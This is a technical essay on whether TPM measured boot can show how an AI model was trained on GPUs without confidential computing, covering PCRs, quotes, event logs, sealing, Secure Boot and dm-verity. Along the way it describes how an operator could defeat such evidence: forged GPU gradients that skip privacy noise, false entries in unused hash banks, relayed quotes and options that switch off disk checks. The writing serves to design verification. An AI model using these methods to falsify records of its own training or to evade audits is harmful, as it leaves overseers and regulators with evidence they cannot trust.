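# TPM measured boot as evidence about AI training runs on hardware without confidential computing

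## What a training record must prove, and why many clusters lack confidential accelerators

In measured boot, each piece of software that starts a computer records a fingerprint of the next piece before running it. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in most servers, stores and signs those fingerprints so that someone elsewhere can check what the machine started. Administrators have long used the technique to find machines with altered firmware or operating systems. It may also help check a developer's account of how it trained an AI model when the accelerators (the GPUs or similar chips that do most of the arithmetic) have no protected mode of their own.

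A developer may publish a checkpoint, the saved weights of a model at one point in training, and claim that a certain program produced it from a certain dataset with a certain amount of computing. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) starts from the problem that readers of a machine-learning paper must either trust the trainer or repeat an expensive run. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that promises differential privacy, a method that adds calibrated noise during training so that no single person's record has much effect on the model. The noise makes the model worse, so the company can gain by leaving it out while still claiming the protection. To catch this, a regulator needs evidence about the training itself.

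### The basic vocabulary

A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. A measurement is a hash of code or data taken before the machine uses it. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute from a message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

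A developer can already use these tools to sign a statement about its own run. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what such a statement should cover, including the data, the code, the software environment, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and random seeds), the type of accelerator, and details of the run such as its start and end times. They bind the statement to the hash of the resulting file, so that nobody can pass it off as a description of another file. The signature identifies who made the statement, but neither the signature nor the hash proves that the statement is true, since a developer can sign a false list of datasets.

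*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a partial remedy, a training service that writes the record itself and does not let users run arbitrary code on the training machine, because such code could falsify the record. This restricts the service's users but not the company that runs it.

Attestation is meant to keep the developer from writing the record. A chip in the machine signs measurements of what the machine has loaded, and a verifier, the party that checks the evidence, compares them with reference values, the measurements it expects from approved software. This evidence is trustworthy only if the chip's private key stays secret. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) points out in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that anyone who extracts the key can forge attestations at will.

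A verifier's trust in a chip usually rests on a chain in which each layer attests to the layer above it, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The component at the bottom, which everyone assumes behaves correctly, is the root of trust. Attestation therefore changes where trust is placed but still requires it. The verifier must rely on the manufacturer's word that a given key sits inside a genuine chip, and anyone who relies on the result must believe that the verifier is independent, a point that *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) makes about attestation in general.

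### Seven claims about a run

"This code and this data produced this checkpoint" sounds like one claim. It is better to split it, because different evidence bears on different parts:

1. A genuine, identified machine produced the record.
2. That machine started an approved boot stack, meaning its firmware, bootloader and operating-system kernel.
3. The machine loaded the approved training code.
4. The run used the stated data and settings.
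5. This checkpoint came from that code and those inputs.
6. The accelerators computed what the software told them to compute.
7. The record is complete: the developer has left out no run that contributed to the model, and the compute total is true.

Proving the early claims does not prove the later ones. Boot evidence identifies a machine and its system software, but it does not show which model or dataset was present unless another component measures those files. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* makes the same point about deployed models and adds that not all deployments include such measurements today.

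Claim 4 covers two kinds of lies about data. Liu and Sharma distinguish a trainer who uses undeclared data, such as benchmark questions, from one who falsely claims to have withheld data. A list of the files that a machine opened might expose the undeclared benchmark. Proving that a machine never used a file is harder, because the list must be complete and the file must not have been loaded under another name or encoding.

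Ge and colleagues describe an attack that shows why claim 6 must be separate from the others. In the design they consider, trusted software on the processor holds the model and applies the privacy noise, while an ordinary GPU computes the gradients, which the software uses to adjust the weights. A dishonest trainer secretly trains a second model without any noise. The GPU then returns forged gradients that pull the official model, step by step, towards the secret one. The approved code has loaded and run exactly as written, and it did produce the checkpoint, but the gradients it received from the GPU were false.

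Completeness differs from the other requirements because it concerns what is absent from the record. Even a perfect attestation of one run does not rule out a second run on another cluster. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges this limit even for protected hardware, which makes workload records harder to falsify but does not prevent a developer from using other software that keeps no such records. To establish the compute total, a verifier would need to know about every machine the developer could have used, information that no chip can provide.

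### Three adversaries

How much a piece of evidence is worth depends on who might want to falsify it.

The outside intruder has no legitimate access and gets in over the network or through the supply chain. Tan and colleagues design for this case, and the threats they consider include compromised software packages, malicious model files and forged provenance records. Here the developer and the verifier want the same thing, so the developer will configure its machines honestly and protect its keys.

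The rogue insider is an employee who has administrator rights on some of the training machines and acts without the organisation's support. They can replace files, change the kernel and interfere with a running job. Other staff still approve the code, hold the signing keys and control physical access to the data centre, and any of them may notice the tampering.

The operator is the organisation that runs the machines, treated as a single actor. It can order its staff to cheat, open the servers, and choose which machines a verifier sees. It may also be the party making the claim, as in the example of the company and the regulator. Liu and Sharma give their malicious trainer full user-level control of the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage, and they allow for collusion by the program that writes the record. The practical version of their system relies on obfuscated software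 that they assume the trainer can neither imitate nor modify. That is a strong assumption about someone who owns the computer, and it explains the appeal of putting the root of trust in hardware. However, Ruiloba Portilla notes that commercial versions of these hardware technologies do not typically aim to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access, which an operator has by definition.

### What a confidential GPU mode adds

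Some recent GPUs offer a confidential computing mode, which isolates a workload from the administrators of the machine it runs on. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which analyses the behaviour of an H100, is the best public account of how NVIDIA's version works. To provide this isolation, the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the host's operating system cannot read it.

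The mode makes three changes that matter for a training record. First, a firewall blocks the host's access to the GPU. Without it, administrators can freely read and modify the GPU's control registers and its memory, which holds weights and gradients during training. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the whole 16 MB register window four bytes at a time. Turning the mode on cut the share of fields that returned values from 7.94% to 0.02% (1,042 fields), and nearly all the rest returned zero. Second, the mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU. Third, the GPU signs a report on its own firmware and configuration, which the verifier compares with values that NVIDIA publishes.

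On an ordinary GPU all of this is missing, and claim 6 suffers most.

The confidential mode also has limits. Gu and colleagues found that commands between the driver and the GPU are encrypted, but much of the bookkeeping data around them is not. A hostile host could alter pointers in that data to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which may partly undermine the integrity of execution. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. The threat model also excludes attacks that open the chip package and probe its interior.

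A more basic problem for training claims is that NVIDIA built the mode to protect a customer from the owner of the host. An operator making such a claim is both customer and owner, and it sits inside the protected virtual machine with full rights over the GPU. The attestation covers the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch. If that software lets the operator log in and swap the dataset, the isolation hides the swap. The verifier therefore has to approve the contents of the virtual machine and also needs a measurement of the data and the checkpoint. None of this addresses claim 7. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training by other means, calls hardware attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary", which seems right even for the best hardware on sale.

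### Why clusters run without it

The most obvious reason is the age of the hardware. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists support for confidential computing starting with the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and continuing with Blackwell, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* adds the newer Rubin platform. Ge and colleagues point out that the V100, the A100 and the RTX 4090 have no confidential computing mode, and they expect the gap to last because GPU clusters are expensive and their owners replace them slowly. Even a GPU with this mode needs a server whose processor supports Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, the features that create confidential virtual machines.

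Custom accelerators are a second large group. Most of Google's TPU systems (the TPU 8tx needs separate discussion) and Amazon's Trainium systems run without a confidential mode. Existing standards offer little to build on. Ruiloba Portilla collected 84 standards relevant to hardware verification and judged only 12 applicable to GPUs. The count is rough because AI tools did much of the sorting, but it is consistent with the history of confidential computing, which developed around processors and mobile phones.

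Confidential mode also slows communication between the many servers in a large training run. GPUs in these runs normally exchange data through GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read GPU memory without going through the processor, but NVIDIA (2025) lists this feature among those that its confidential mode does not support. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain that data must instead go from the GPU to its processor, across to the other server's processor and then to the other GPU, through encrypted staging buffers that are much slower than the direct path. A newer standard, TDISP, should eventually let GPUs and network cards join the protected domain directly, though the platform they tested did not yet support it. Confidential mode also disables GPU kernel profiling and makes engineers' usual timing functions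 unreliable.

The remaining reason is performance overhead, and the published figures differ greatly. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with confidential computing on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers training in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and the GPUs pool their gradients at each step. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) covers serving rather than training, using one H100 that kept swapping language models of seven to eight billion parameters in and out of memory.

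| Benchmark | Hardware | Workload | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, Intel TDX | Training, dense 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | Step takes 15.8 s instead of 13.95 s (13% longer) |
| Same | Same | Training, same size, 8-bit | 18.0 s instead of 14.5 s (24% longer) |
| Same | Same | Training, mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 2.40 s instead of 2.16 s (11% longer) |
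| Same | Four or eight B200s | Serving a 229-billion-parameter model | Throughput about 1.5% lower on four GPUs, 3% on eight |
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs, encryption emulated | Data-parallel training, six models | Step time 8.68× on average; GPT-2-XL 41.6×, or 3.03× after tuning |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Serving with model swapping | Throughput 45–70% higher with the mode off |

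The 13% penalty and the forty-fold slowdown do not describe quite the same technology. NVIDIA had not released the drivers for confidential training across several GPUs when Lee and colleagues did their work, so they wrote their own encryption routines and ran them on the GPUs. They checked the routines against a real H100 in confidential mode, but only on a single GPU, so the check did not cover traffic between GPUs. Their arithmetic does explain where the slowdown comes from. With *n* GPUs and *k* gradient exchanges per step, each GPU must perform 4*k*(*n* − 1) rounds of encryption and authentication. For GPT-2-XL on four GPUs, *k* is 142, so each GPU performs 1,704 rounds per step. Tuning cut the slowdown from 41.6× to 3.03× by packing the gradients into fewer, larger exchanges, which reduces *k*.

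The B200 figures are the better guide for current hardware. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training penalty in these figures to encrypted traffic between GPUs, the same cause Lee and colleagues identified, and find the matrix arithmetic itself unaffected. A 13% penalty would add almost twelve days to a ninety-day run. A developer that trains on its own machines has little commercial reason to accept that delay, because it has no cloud provider to hide its work from. The 13% figure also applies only within one server. None of these benchmarks measures training across several servers, where the loss of GPUDirect RDMA should slow training most.

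The obvious substitutes for confidential accelerators add far more overhead. Ge and colleagues found that moving a whole training job into a confidential virtual machine without GPUs slowed it by a factor of 8.0 to 9.2 on their language-model tasks and about 20 on a small image task. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier check a computation without seeing its inputs, can by their account increase overhead more than a thousandfold even for a model of ten million parameters. An owner of A100s who wants to offer an outsider some evidence with little overhead must use what the servers already contain, where the TPM is the component made for signing measurements.

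## How a TPM records measurements and signs them

The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019), the industry standard for TPMs, describes a TPM as a component whose internal state is separate from that of the computer it reports on. Software on the computer can access that state only through a fixed set of commands. Attestation relies mainly on two of these commands, one that adds a measurement to the TPM's record and one that signs the record.

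### Extending a register

The record sits in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), each just large enough to hold one hash. A typical TPM has 24 of them, as the Linux company SUSE explains in its guide to remote attestation, and it keeps a separate bank of registers for each hash function it supports, such as SHA-256 or SHA-384. Most registers start at all zeros when the machine resets. After that, software can change them only through the extend operation:

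PCR_new = H(PCR_old ‖ digest)

Here H is the bank's hash function, the digest is the new measurement, and ‖ joins two strings of bits end to end. The TPM stores only the result, so it can combine any number of measurements in one register.

NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches, which connect the servers in many AI clusters, give a small example. At start-up they record three programs in PCR 4: a first-stage loader called Shim, the bootloader GRUB and the operating-system kernel. Call the hashes of these programs d₁, d₂ and d₃. Counting only these events, the register goes through the following values:

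- P₀ = 00…0
- P₁ = H(P₀ ‖ d₁)
- P₂ = H(P₁ ‖ d₂)
- P₃ = H(P₂ ‖ d₃) = H(H(H(00…0 ‖ d₁) ‖ d₂) ‖ d₃)

The register's final value depends on the order of the measurements because each step takes the previous result as an input. If GRUB's hash (d₂) were added before Shim's (d₁), the register would end at H(H(H(00…0 ‖ d₂) ‖ d₁) ‖ d₃), a different value, even though the same three programs had loaded.

Nobody can remove an entry once it is recorded. Suppose an attacker replaces GRUB with a tampered bootloader whose hash is m, and Shim records it. The register now holds H(P₁ ‖ m). Once running, the tampered bootloader can extend the register any number of times, but to hide its presence it would need a digest x for which H(H(P₁ ‖ m) ‖ x) = P₂. A sound hash function makes it infeasible to find an input that hashes to a chosen value.

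Any software that can send commands to the TPM can extend a register with any digest, because the password for extending it is empty unless the platform's designers have put the register under special authorisation. Some registers can also be reset without a reboot, so a verifier should not base a claim about the boot on them.

### Requesting a quote

A quote is the TPM's signed report on its registers. The exchange runs as follows:

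1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it with a list of the registers it wants reported.
2. An ordinary program on the machine passes the request to the TPM and names the key that should sign.
3. The TPM joins the selected register values, lowest number first, and hashes them into one composite digest.
4. It puts this digest into a standard structure, together with the nonce, the list of registers, the name of the signing key, the version of the TPM's own firmware, and its clock and reset counters.
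5. It hashes the structure and signs the result.
6. The program sends the signed structure back, along with the register values and the event log.

The program has to read the register values separately, because a TPM 2.0 quote contains only their digest. If other software extends a register between the two operations, the values will not match the digest. The Trusted Computing Group suggests reading the registers before and after the quote, or checking the values against the digest locally and repeating the quote until they match.

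The nonce proves that the TPM signed after the verifier sent its request, so the machine cannot answer with an old quote. Without the counters, a machine could attest to an approved system, reboot into another to do its work, then reboot into the approved system and attest again, undetected. A counter called resetCount goes up each time the TPM starts afresh, so a verifier could take quotes at the start and end of a training job and check that resetCount had not changed. Equal counts rule out an ordinary reboot into another system, but not a change that needs no reboot. For privacy, the TPM usually adds a constant secret offset to the counters, which hides their absolute values but leaves differences between quotes visible.

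The TPM's clock is weaker evidence. Software cannot set it back without clearing the TPM for a new owner, but anyone who holds the owner's password can set it forward or change its speed by up to about 32%. An operator has this password on its own machines. A verifier that wants to know how long a job took should rely on its own record of when it sent each nonce.

### Replaying the event log

The verifier needs the event log to learn which programs ran, because a composite digest does not identify them. The log lists the individual measurements, and the firmware and operating system keep it in ordinary memory, where an administrator can edit it.

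The verifier first checks the signature and the nonce. For each selected register, it then starts from the initial value and repeats the extend operation for each of that register's log entries. It hashes the resulting values together and compares the hash with the composite digest in the quote. For the switch, replaying a log containing d₁, d₂ and d₃ gives P₃. If someone deletes the GRUB entry, the replay gives H(P₁ ‖ d₃) instead and the comparison fails, so the log does not need its own signature.

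This protects the digests but not the labels that describe each event. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, an essay on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, points out that the labels are not included in the hash. Somebody could relabel a tampered bootloader as a harmless configuration file without changing the result of the replay, so the verifier has to judge entries by their digests.

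### Which machine answered

To check that a key belongs to a genuine TPM, a verifier starts with the endorsement key (EK), which the TPM derives from a secret seed inside it. The manufacturer normally issues a certificate for the EK's public half. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0* bases the certificate's format on X.509, the standard also used for website certificates. An EK without a certificate from an issuer the verifier trusts is no better evidence of a genuine TPM than a key generated by a software emulator.

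A TPM normally signs quotes with an attestation key (AK), which the owner has it create, rather than with the EK. If the EK signed them, anyone who collected the signatures could link all of the machine's activity through one permanent identity. An AK can sign only hashes that the TPM has computed. Every report that a TPM generates begins with a fixed marker, and the TPM will not let an AK sign outside data that begins with that marker. An administrator therefore cannot write a false quote and get the AK to sign it. An unrestricted signing key lacks this protection, so a verifier must check the type of key as well as the signature.

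One step is still missing, because the manufacturer's certificate covers the EK and the quote carries the AK's signature. An exchange called credential activation ties the two together. In Keylime, the open-source attestation software that SUSE documents, a service called the registrar runs it when a machine enrols:

1. The machine sends the registrar its EK certificate and the public part of its AK.
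2. The registrar checks the certificate and the AK's attributes, including that the key can never leave its TPM. It then picks a random secret.
3. It encrypts the secret under a key derived from a random seed and the AK's name, which is a hash of the AK's public part. It adds an integrity code that also covers the name, and encrypts the seed so that only the EK's private half can recover it.
4. The TPM recovers the seed, confirms that the AK with that name is loaded inside it, and only then releases the secret.
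5. The machine returns the secret, and the registrar accepts the AK.

If the supposed AK were a file on an administrator's laptop, no TPM would release the secret.

After this exchange, a valid quote proves that a particular genuine TPM signed particular register values after the verifier sent its nonce. It does not prove which server contains that TPM. The server's manufacturer can vouch for that in a platform certificate, which links the TPM to a specific machine. Without that certificate or an inventory the verifier has checked itself, the verifier has to trust the operator about which server the TPM is in.

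The nonce travels through ordinary software, so a server running unapproved code could forward the request to one running approved code and return that server's quote. A verifier that knows only that the quote came from one of the operator's genuine TPMs would not notice. The exchange also does not identify the accelerators attached to the machine.

A training record may also have to convince someone years later, when a quantum computer might be able to forge signatures made with today's common algorithms. The Trusted Computing Group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026) announces two quantum-resistant algorithms for TPMs: ML-KEM, whose uses include endorsement keys, and ML-DSA, whose uses include attestation keys. Version 185 of the standard added both, and the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* page lists that version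 as current and dates it to March 2026. The Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* names a further profile that sets the minimum requirements for PC-type machines. Servers built around A100s shipped years before the new version and profile.

### Sealing a secret to a boot state

A remote verifier decides how to act on a quote. With sealing, the TPM itself releases a secret, or allows the use of a key, only while chosen registers hold given values.

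An auditor could ask for a signing key of this kind, so that any signature from it implies the machine had booted an approved system. The TPM does not let anyone remove the condition from an existing key. When the TPM checks the registers, it also records the value of an internal counter that rises with nearly every register update. If the counter has changed by the time software tries to use the key, the attempt fails.

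Sealing is hard to maintain because a firmware update changes the register values, and the machine then loses access to its own secret. The Trusted Computing Group calls this brittleness and offers a workaround, in which the condition names a signing authority instead of fixed values and the TPM accepts any set of values that the authority has signed. Whoever holds the authority's key decides what counts as an approved boot. If the operator holds it, sealing may still stop an intruder or a rogue insider, but it does not constrain the operator. A regulator could hold the key instead, but would then have to sign every firmware and kernel update in the cluster.

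Once the TPM has released a sealed password or decryption key to the operating system, software with enough privileges can also copy it from ordinary memory. A sealed signing key does not have this weakness.

### Discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs

TPMs that accept the same commands can be built in very different ways. A discrete TPM is a separate chip with its own processor and memory, connected to the main board by a slow bus. The verifier must trust both the chip's manufacturer and the wiring, because someone who opens the server may be able to forge traffic on the bus.

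A firmware TPM runs on the computer's main processor in a protected mode such as Arm's TrustZone, using hardware-protected memory that ordinary software can't access. Microsoft's *How Windows uses the TPM* describes a related design in which the TPM shares a chipset with other components but stays logically separate. A firmware TPM has no external TPM bus to tamper with, but the verifier relies on the processor's manufacturer, the isolation between modes, and the firmware that implements the TPM.

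A virtual TPM (vTPM) is software that acts as a TPM for a virtual machine. It usually runs in the hypervisor, the program that hosts virtual machines, or inside a confidential virtual machine. Unmitigated Risk notes that anyone who compromises the hypervisor also compromises the vTPM. A customer who rents a machine may be willing to trust the cloud provider, which certifies the vTPM's key. But if an operator hosts the vTPM on its own servers and also makes the claim about training, it controls the software that signs the evidence.

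Every type depends on the TPM's own firmware. A quote includes a firmware version number, but that same firmware supplies the number. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *New TPM specification redefines firmware security for connected devices* (2025), administrators previously had to assume that a TPM was running the expected firmware, and the revised standard lets them check this cryptographically.

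### The missing reference values

If the signature is valid, the AK belongs to a known server and the log replays correctly, the verifier has a list of hashes but still needs to identify what was hashed. Unmitigated Risk reports that no public database of known-good TPM measurements has ever existed, although TPMs have been standard equipment for about twenty years.

A fleet with three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three initial RAM disks (the small file systems that Linux loads at start-up) has 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations of register values for one hardware model, and 360 for five models. The order of events can also vary between boots of the same software, for instance when devices respond in a different sequence, and any change in order changes the final register value.

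With an event log, a verifier can check each entry separately, so it needs only 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 approved hashes for the same model and can accept entries in a different order. The attestation services of Intel, Google and Microsoft Azure check properties of the log instead of fixed register values.

Firmware measurements are harder for an outsider to check than kernel measurements. The log entry for a piece of firmware often gives only a memory address and a size. Intel keeps some of its measurement methods under non-disclosure agreements, and Dell adds configuration data to PCR 6 in an undocumented format. An outsider can compile a kernel from public source code and compute its hash, if the build gives the same result every time, but cannot do this for closed-source firmware.

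Organisations therefore record measurements from a machine they believe to be clean and use those as their reference values. This is sensible for a company guarding against intruders, because the company knows what it installed. For an outsider, the evidence is nearly circular, because if the operator supplies both the machine and the reference values, a match proves only that the machine still boots the same software as when the values were recorded, not that the software was acceptable.

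Standards for publishing better reference values already exist. The Trusted Computing Group has a format called the Reference Integrity Manifest, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has developed a compact equivalent, CoRIM. RFC 9683, an internet standard for network devices, requires software suppliers to provide signed reference values. According to Unmitigated Risk, most manufacturers still do not publish these values, because nothing obliges them to.

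Some projects try to work without the manufacturers. System Transparency and pcr-oracle support signed baselines, in which a security team approves new register values by signing them with its own key, much like the signing authority in sealing. Others work on transparency logs, public append-only lists that would make it hard for a vendor to give one customer a different firmware image from the one everyone else gets. Google runs such a log for the factory images of its Pixel phones, and researchers are extending the method to server firmware. As of April 2026, neither vendor-signed measurements nor a transparency log for them existed at scale for servers.

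Training clusters may be an easier case than the fleets that Unmitigated Risk discusses, since an operator often buys thousands of nearly identical servers and runs the same system image on all of them. One agreement with the server's manufacturer to sign its firmware measurements could cover a large part of a cluster. The verifier would still have to decide whether to approve firmware it cannot inspect.

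### What a TPM cannot observe

Microsoft describes TPMs as passive, meaning that they receive commands and return responses. A TPM does not read the server's disk, main memory or GPUs, and it cannot compare a digest with the program it is supposed to describe. Software can send the TPM raw data to hash instead of a finished digest, up to 1,024 bytes per command, but software still chooses the data.

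Suppose the firmware records the boot in the SHA-256 bank but leaves an active SHA-384 bank at its initial values. An unapproved operating system can later extend the SHA-384 registers with all the approved digests in the right order. A verifier that asks for the SHA-384 bank then receives a validly signed quote from a genuine TPM for a boot that didn't happen.

The same limit applies after a correctly measured boot. If an administrator alters the running kernel three hours into a training job and no software reports the change to the TPM, the registers keep their values and the next quote still matches.

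The record therefore depends on the code that does the measuring, beginning with the first instructions that the main processor runs after a reset. The Trusted Computing Group counts this code among the roots of trust. If the code sends the TPM a false hash of the next program, the TPM still signs the false record with a valid signature.

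## Measured boot of a training node

A training node might be a bare-metal server, where a single operating system controls all the hardware, with eight GPUs and a discrete TPM. After power-on, several programs run in turn before the server can accept a training job, and each has to record the next before starting it. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) sets the rules for the firmware's part, reserving PCRs 0 to 7 for firmware and leaving PCRs 8 to 15 to the operating system. For Linux, the UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry* lists which program writes to each register.

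### From power-on to the kernel

After a reset, the processor first runs a fixed piece of code, the static root of trust for measurement, which only the manufacturer should be able to change. The TPM has to reset when the processor does and at no other time, because software that could reset the TPM alone could send it the digests of an approved boot. On some machines this code records its own hash, which proves little, since a tampered version could record the original's hash. On other machines, the processor measures the earliest code before the platform firmware starts.

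The first code hashes the rest of the platform firmware into PCR 0. This firmware implements UEFI, the standard interface between firmware and operating systems, and makes most of the later measurements. It records its settings, the boot order and any processor microcode update, then loads option ROMs, which are small drivers stored on add-in cards such as network adapters.

An option ROM runs on the server's main processor, so its hash gives no information about the firmware that runs inside the card. The specification recommends, but does not yet require, that the platform firmware also collect internal firmware measurements from GPUs and other cards and add them to PCR 2.

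Just before trying to start an operating system, the firmware adds a fixed separator value to each of PCRs 0 to 7. Software can still extend these registers later, but its entries follow the separator in the log. The firmware then measures and runs the bootloader. On a conventional Linux server this is Shim, which starts GRUB. GRUB records the kernel command line (the text options the kernel receives at start-up) and every file it reads. TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains* traces this behavior in GRUB's source code.

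| What runs or takes effect | What measures it | PCR |
|---|---|---|
| First code | Itself, or the processor | 0 |
| Rest of the platform firmware | First code | 0 |
| Firmware settings, boot order, microcode | Platform firmware | 1 |
| Option ROMs | Platform firmware | 2 |
| Option ROM settings | The card's driver | 3 |
| Secure Boot status and keys | Platform firmware and Shim | 7 |
| Shim | Platform firmware | 4 |
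| GRUB | Shim | 4 |
| Partition table | Platform firmware | 5 |
| Kernel command line | GRUB | 8 |
| Kernel and initial RAM disk | GRUB | 9 |

The log of a real machine is harder to interpret than the table suggests. NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation* (2026) examines one from a Dell machine. PCR 2 held measurements of 29 drivers, most of which the log identified only by length, memory address and device path. PCRs 3 and 6 held only the separator. PCR 7 showed that Secure Boot was off, as was the protection that limits devices' access to memory.

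PCR 4 also records failed attempts to boot from other devices. A verifier should not skip those entries, because malicious code that ran first could add a false entry to make its own boot look like a failed attempt.

The Trusted Computing Group requires firmware to extend every active hash bank, so that an operating system cannot fill an unused one with false measurements. If the owner switches measurement off, the firmware must still add the separator to PCRs 0 to 7. If the first code to run cannot start the TPM properly, it must make the TPM inaccessible until the next power cycle, or disable or restart the machine. A quote cannot prove that a manufacturer's firmware follows these rules.

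### Secure Boot compared with measured boot

Secure Boot applies to the same sequence of programs. Before running an image, the firmware checks it against a list of accepted keys and hashes and a list of revoked ones, and blocks it if it fails. Secure Boot does not send the results outside the machine. Measured boot records images but does not block them, so a server with a tampered bootloader starts normally and the tampering appears in the record.

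A provenance record must include the measurements because a signature check does not show an outsider which program ran. A Linux distributor signs many kernels, and Secure Boot accepts each one until someone revokes it. The operator can also turn Secure Boot off or enrol its own keys. A verifier can detect this from PCR 7, which covers the firmware's keys, and PCR 14, where Shim records keys that the machine's owner has added.

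The manual for systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, describes an attack that shows how measured boot differs from Secure Boot. Signed add-on files can append options to the kernel command line, and systemd applies the files in order of filename. The signature does not cover the filename, so an attacker who can write to the boot partition can rename the files to reorder the options, which may change how the kernel behaves. Every signature stays valid, so Secure Boot accepts the result, but PCR 12, which records the add-ons, ends at a different value.

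Secure Boot is still useful because it stops an unsigned bootloader before it runs. PCR 7 also records which key or hash the firmware used to approve each image, so a verifier can accept any bootloader signed with a particular key instead of keeping a hash for every version. This gives the verifier less information about what ran, but the reference value changes much less often.

### One hash for the whole disk image

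A unified kernel image (UKI) simplifies the record by combining the kernel, its command line, the initial RAM disk and a small start-up program called the stub in one file with a single signature. The firmware hashes the whole file into PCR 4. The stub then records each part in PCR 11, first its name and then its contents, in the order that the UAPI Group's *UAPI.5 Unified Kernel Images (UKI)* specifies. Anyone who has the file can calculate these measurements in advance. During start-up, systemd adds fixed strings to PCR 11, such as "sysinit" and "ready", which are also predictable.

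The GPU driver and training libraries are usually too large for this file and sit in the root file system, the main disk image of the operating system. A Linux feature called dm-verity can extend the measurement to them. As the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* describes, it makes the image read-only and checks it against a tree of hashes. For a 40 GiB image in 4,096-byte blocks, the tree has the following levels:

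1. The image has 10,485,760 data blocks. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so one block holds 128 hashes, and the hashes of all the data blocks fill 81,920 blocks.
2. The hashes of those 81,920 blocks fill 640 blocks.
3. The hashes of those 640 blocks fill 5 blocks.
4. The hashes of those 5 blocks fit in one block, and the hash of that block is the root hash.

The whole tree takes about 323 MiB, or 0.8% of the image. When a program reads a data block from disk, the kernel hashes the block, compares the result with the stored hash, and works up the tree to the root hash. This takes at most five hash computations. The read fails if any comparison fails.

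dm-verity doesn't check the root hash itself, so the hash has to come from a trusted source. Whoever builds the system can put it on the kernel command line, where systemd accepts it as the option `roothash=`, and embed that command line in the UKI. The quote then covers PCR 11, PCR 11 covers the command line, and the root hash on the command line covers every block of the disk image. If the image contains the GPU driver, the library that moves gradients between GPUs and a framework such as PyTorch, the 64-character root hash covers them all. Amazon's Attestable AMIs use a similar design on rented machines.

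A verifier can check what this value represents without trusting the operator. It can request a copy of the image, calculate the root hash, compare it with the one in the measured command line, and examine the files.

Some options weaken or disable the protection. With `ignore_corruption`, the kernel logs a bad block but lets the read go ahead. With `check_at_most_once`, the kernel checks each data block only on the first read, so it misses later tampering with the disk. The option `systemd.verity=no` disables the component that uses command-line settings to set up the check. When Secure Boot is on, the stub ignores attempts to replace the command line embedded in a UKI, but it still accepts signed add-ons and extra options from firmware-supplied tables. The stub records both in PCR 12, so a verifier that checks only PCR 11 could approve a server whose disk check is off.

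### What the root hash leaves out

Training jobs commonly run in containers, packages that include their own copies of libraries. The root hash does not cover a container downloaded after boot, and the job may use the container's version of PyTorch rather than the one in the measured image. Datasets and checkpoints usually sit on network file systems, as do many training scripts, and the hash does not cover these either. A server with a read-only disk image also needs writable storage, often a file system held in memory, and a program placed there can run without dm-verity checking it.

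Even for the measured image, the kernel checks each block only when reading it from disk into memory, so it does not detect later changes to the copy in memory.

One solution is to build the training environment into the measured image, but then every change to the code requires a new image and a reboot. Another is to measure files as the server opens them, using Linux's IMA.

As a middle option, recent versions of systemd record the root hash of each additional dm-verity image in an extra register called "verity" before activating the image. Standard PCRs are scarce, so systemd builds this register from the TPM's general storage. Anyone with access to the TPM can delete and recreate such storage, which would clear the record. To expose this, systemd records a hash of the register's attributes in PCR 9 and allows the first write only while the initial RAM disk is running. The register covers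 only images that systemd itself activates, so it does not record a container that other software unpacks into an ordinary directory.

### Measured boot in NVIDIA's Infra Controller

Operators already use measured boot to decide whether to admit a machine to a cluster. NVIDIA's *NICo* describes the Infra Controller as an open-source suite for managing bare-metal machines, aimed at NVIDIA's cloud partners and other infrastructure operators. The first of its principles in NVIDIA's *Overview* is "The machine is untrustworthy". When a new server arrives, NICo proceeds as follows:

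1. The server starts a discovery image called scout, which contacts NICo's central service.
2. The service sends a challenge, which scout can answer only with the help of the TPM. Scout also supplies the TPM's endorsement certificate and the PCR values.
3. The service checks the certificate against manufacturers' certificates that an administrator has installed by hand. It then compares the PCR values with approved sets for machines of the same vendor, model and firmware version.
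4. If everything matches, the service issues the certificates that scout needs for further communication. If not, scout repeats its request once a minute for up to ten years.

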